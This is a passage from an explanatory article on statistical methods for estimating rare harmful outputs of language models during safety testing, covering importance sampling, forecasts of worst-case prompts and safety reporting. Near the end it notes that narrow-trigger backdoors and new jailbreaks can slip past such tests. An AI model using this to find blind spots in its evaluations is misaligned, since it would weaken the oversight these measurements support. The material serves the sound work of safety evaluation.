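None of this helps if one prompt in a hundred million triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton estimate such probabilities by searching for bad prompts and then correcting for the search. Let $d(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in the mix that the tester cares about, and $q(x)$ its probability in a second mix that favours suspicious prompts. The chance that a random prompt makes the model output token $t$ is

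$$\Pr(\text{output } t) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{output on } x \text{ is } t\}\right]$$

Importance sampling corrects for testing some prompts more often than they normally occur. It weights each sample by the prompt's normal probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always triggers the failure. If the tester puts the phrase in half of the prompts, half of the samples fail, but each counts for only two millionths, so the average is the correct one in a million.

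The search that worked best on the largest model takes a random walk through possible prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the model's score for the target token. A simpler search adjusts each position in the prompt independently. Another method doesn't need a successful search. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. With $n$ prompts, this gives $n^2$ artificial records, some of which may produce the target token even if none of the real prompts did.

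Each method had a budget of about 65,000 model calls per estimate. Wu and Hilton got the true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running 4.3 billion random prompts. They scored the estimates with a loss that depends on the ratio $r$ of the true probability to the estimate:

$$L = r - \ln r - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the loss treats false reassurance as the worse mistake. The averages over eight kinds of artificial prompt were:

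| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined internal activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, each position independent | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A method would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were 3.8 times too low, or if every estimate were 11 times too high. Such estimates are rough, but ordinary sampling on this budget gives almost no information.

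These scores make the methods look somewhat better than they are. When a search finds no prompt that triggers the output, its estimate is zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

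They also propose a new estimator that works on internal activity. Let $s$ be the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the model outputs the target when $s$ is above zero. Instead of waiting for that to happen, the method climbs toward it through a series of levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$:

$$\Pr(s \ge 0) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\prod_{j=2}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_j \mid s \ge L_{j-1})$$

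Six steps with a one-in-ten chance each make a one-in-a-million event, and a one-in-ten chance is easy to measure.

On the same benchmark, when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new estimator beat the older methods for the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied with the best of them for the 2-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on which mistake is worse. For an audit of catastrophic failures, an estimator that tends to overestimate may well be preferable.

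Both papers deal with input-space rarity, the kind that matters most for a narrowed model, but their setups are much simpler than chatbots. The models have at most four layers, the prompts are strings of independently drawn tokens, and a "failure" is a single token under greedy decoding. The new estimator can also reach internal activations that no actual text produces, and Parulekar and Liu say that its estimates are not safety certificates.

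### Reweighting responses

Angell and colleagues use the same trick on the other kind of rarity. They keep the prompt fixed and draw responses from a version of the model that fails more often. If $\pi$ is the real model, $q$ the failure-prone version and $h(y_i)$ equals 1 when a judge labels response $y_i$ harmful, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

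If a prompt fails once in 10,000 samples, there is a 95% chance that 500 ordinary samples will show no failure. If the failure-prone version gives a harmful response half the time, and each of those responses is 5,000 times as likely as it would be from the real model, about 250 of its 500 samples will be harmful. Counting each of these as 1/5,000 of a failure and dividing the total by 500 gives an estimate of about one in 10,000.

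In practice the weights are uneven, which reduces the advantage. Even so, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, on 20 leading questions for each, and helped most where the bad behaviour was rarest.

This tool helps find failures that are rare among a prompt's samples, as with the many requests that needed up to 10,000 samples to produce a harmful response. It adds little for a prompt that fails most of the time, since five ordinary samples would include a failure at least 97% of the time. It also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

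A judge's mistakes can distort the estimate more here than in ordinary sampling. Refusals are usually more likely under the real model than under the failure-prone one, so they carry large weights. If a refusal has a weight of 2 and the judge mislabels it as harmful, the mistake adds 0.4 percentage points to an estimate based on 500 samples. The true rate in the example is 0.01%, so the estimate would be about 40 times too high. If the failure-prone version rarely produces the kind of harmful response that the real model gives, the estimate will usually be too low, which is harder to notice because the samples contain no sign of it.

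### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know about the worst of the next 100,000. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the prompts in the test that came closest to failing. They convert each prompt's failure probability $p$ into an elicitation score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$. It is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for one half. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in a straight line:

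$$\ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the left side to $\ln(1/n)$ and solving for the score gives the score to expect from the worst of $n$ prompts. Converting that score back to a probability gives the prompt's failure probability.

A test can be used to forecast failures even if none were seen during it. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred fails once in a million samples, and the worst in a thousand fails once in 10,000. The line then implies that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5. The forecast failure rate is 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

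They tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the misses must often have been large. A simpler forecast that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecast.

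Most of these tests measured failure as the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other wording. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full responses and checked them for a key ingredient or step. The average forecast error was only 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. This result is more relevant to finding failing prompts, though it covers one model and 10,000 prompts.

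The method uses small failure probabilities on tested prompts to predict large ones on untested prompts. This requires the probabilities to rise smoothly from small to large, and narrowing the output distribution may prevent that. In the invented case described earlier, training leaves one prompt in a thousand failing 95.7% of the time and the rest failing once in 22 million samples. A test of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of the bad ones. If that happened, the ten highest scores would all be the same, and there would be no trend to extrapolate. A backdoor with a narrow trigger would make the forecast fail in the same way.

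Angell and colleagues make a related forecast without assuming a straight line. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of tested prompts whose failure probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of tested prompts exceed the threshold, 100 new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The forecast was accurate when $F$ was estimated from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and checked on the other 70%. But the split was random and each original request had 25 rewordings, so most original requests probably had rewordings in both parts. New requests would be a harder test. The formula also returns zero whenever no tested prompt exceeds the threshold, regardless of the number of users.

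### When users send different prompts

All of these estimates apply to a particular set or mix of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and say they did not study what happens otherwise. Wu and Hilton need an exact formula for the probability of each prompt, and nobody has one for real users. An estimate for a single prompt stays correct for that prompt, but may be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 requests 100 times each, first in the original wording and then in the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

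Narrowing makes the mix of prompts in the test matter more. If the concentrated model always fails on its bad prompts, and these go from one in a thousand in the test to one in fifty in use, its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2%.

Testers can report a separate failure rate for each type of prompt, so that a company whose customers send an unusual mix of prompts can work out its own overall rate. If a model fails on 2% of prompts of one type and 0.01% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.11% when the risky type makes up 5% of prompts and 1% when it makes up half. Separate rates don't help with types of prompt that the tester never thought of.

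Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a mix so wide that it gives every possible prompt at least some small probability. A simple inequality shows what this would buy. If the wide mix gives each prompt at least a fraction $c$ of its probability in real use, then

$$\text{failure rate in use} \le \frac{\text{failure rate on the wide mix}}{c}$$

If $c$ is one in a million, a failure rate of one in a billion on the wide mix would guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.1% in use, which is one reason to care about such small probabilities. This guarantee is still only an idea for real chatbots, because current methods can't measure such low rates on realistic prompts, and $c$ would be hard to establish for attackers who are looking for gaps.

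Jones and colleagues propose the more practical option of continuing to measure after release. By tracking the highest failure probabilities among the prompts users actually send, the developer can update the forecast as use changes. A new jailbreak could still work before the developer has measured it.

### What a safety report should state

Readers can't interpret a failure rate without knowing how the tester divided the samples among prompts. A safety report should give the number of distinct prompts and where they came from, the number of samples per prompt, and the temperature. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, adds that testers should fix the number of attempts in advance and state the judge, the stopping rule, the uncertainty, and how much the attempts depend on one another. The rate of success within one attempt and the rate within 100 attempts measure different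 things, so they shouldn't be ranked together.

The report should also give the spread of failure probabilities, not just their mean. The raw spread exaggerates the differences between prompts when there are few samples of each. If every prompt fails exactly half the time, 3% of them will still fail five times out of five. Testers can correct for this by subtracting the expected noise. If $\hat p$ is the share of a prompt's $k$ samples that failed, then

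$$V_{\text{between}} \approx \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) - \frac{\text{average of } \hat p(1-\hat p)}{k-1}$$

Estimating the spread requires at least two samples from the same prompt, so a tester who uses every call on a new prompt can't do it. The tester could instead repeat a random subset of the prompts.

Suppose a report covers 2,000 prompts, each sampled five times at temperature 1, and 80 of the 10,000 responses are bad. The mean failure rate is 0.8%. The report should also state that nine prompts failed all five times, four failed twice and 27 failed once. After the correction, the standard deviation between prompts is about 7 percentage points, and the nine worst prompts account for more than half of the failures. If every prompt had the same 0.8% failure rate, about 79 prompts would fail at least once, and almost certainly none would fail all five times.
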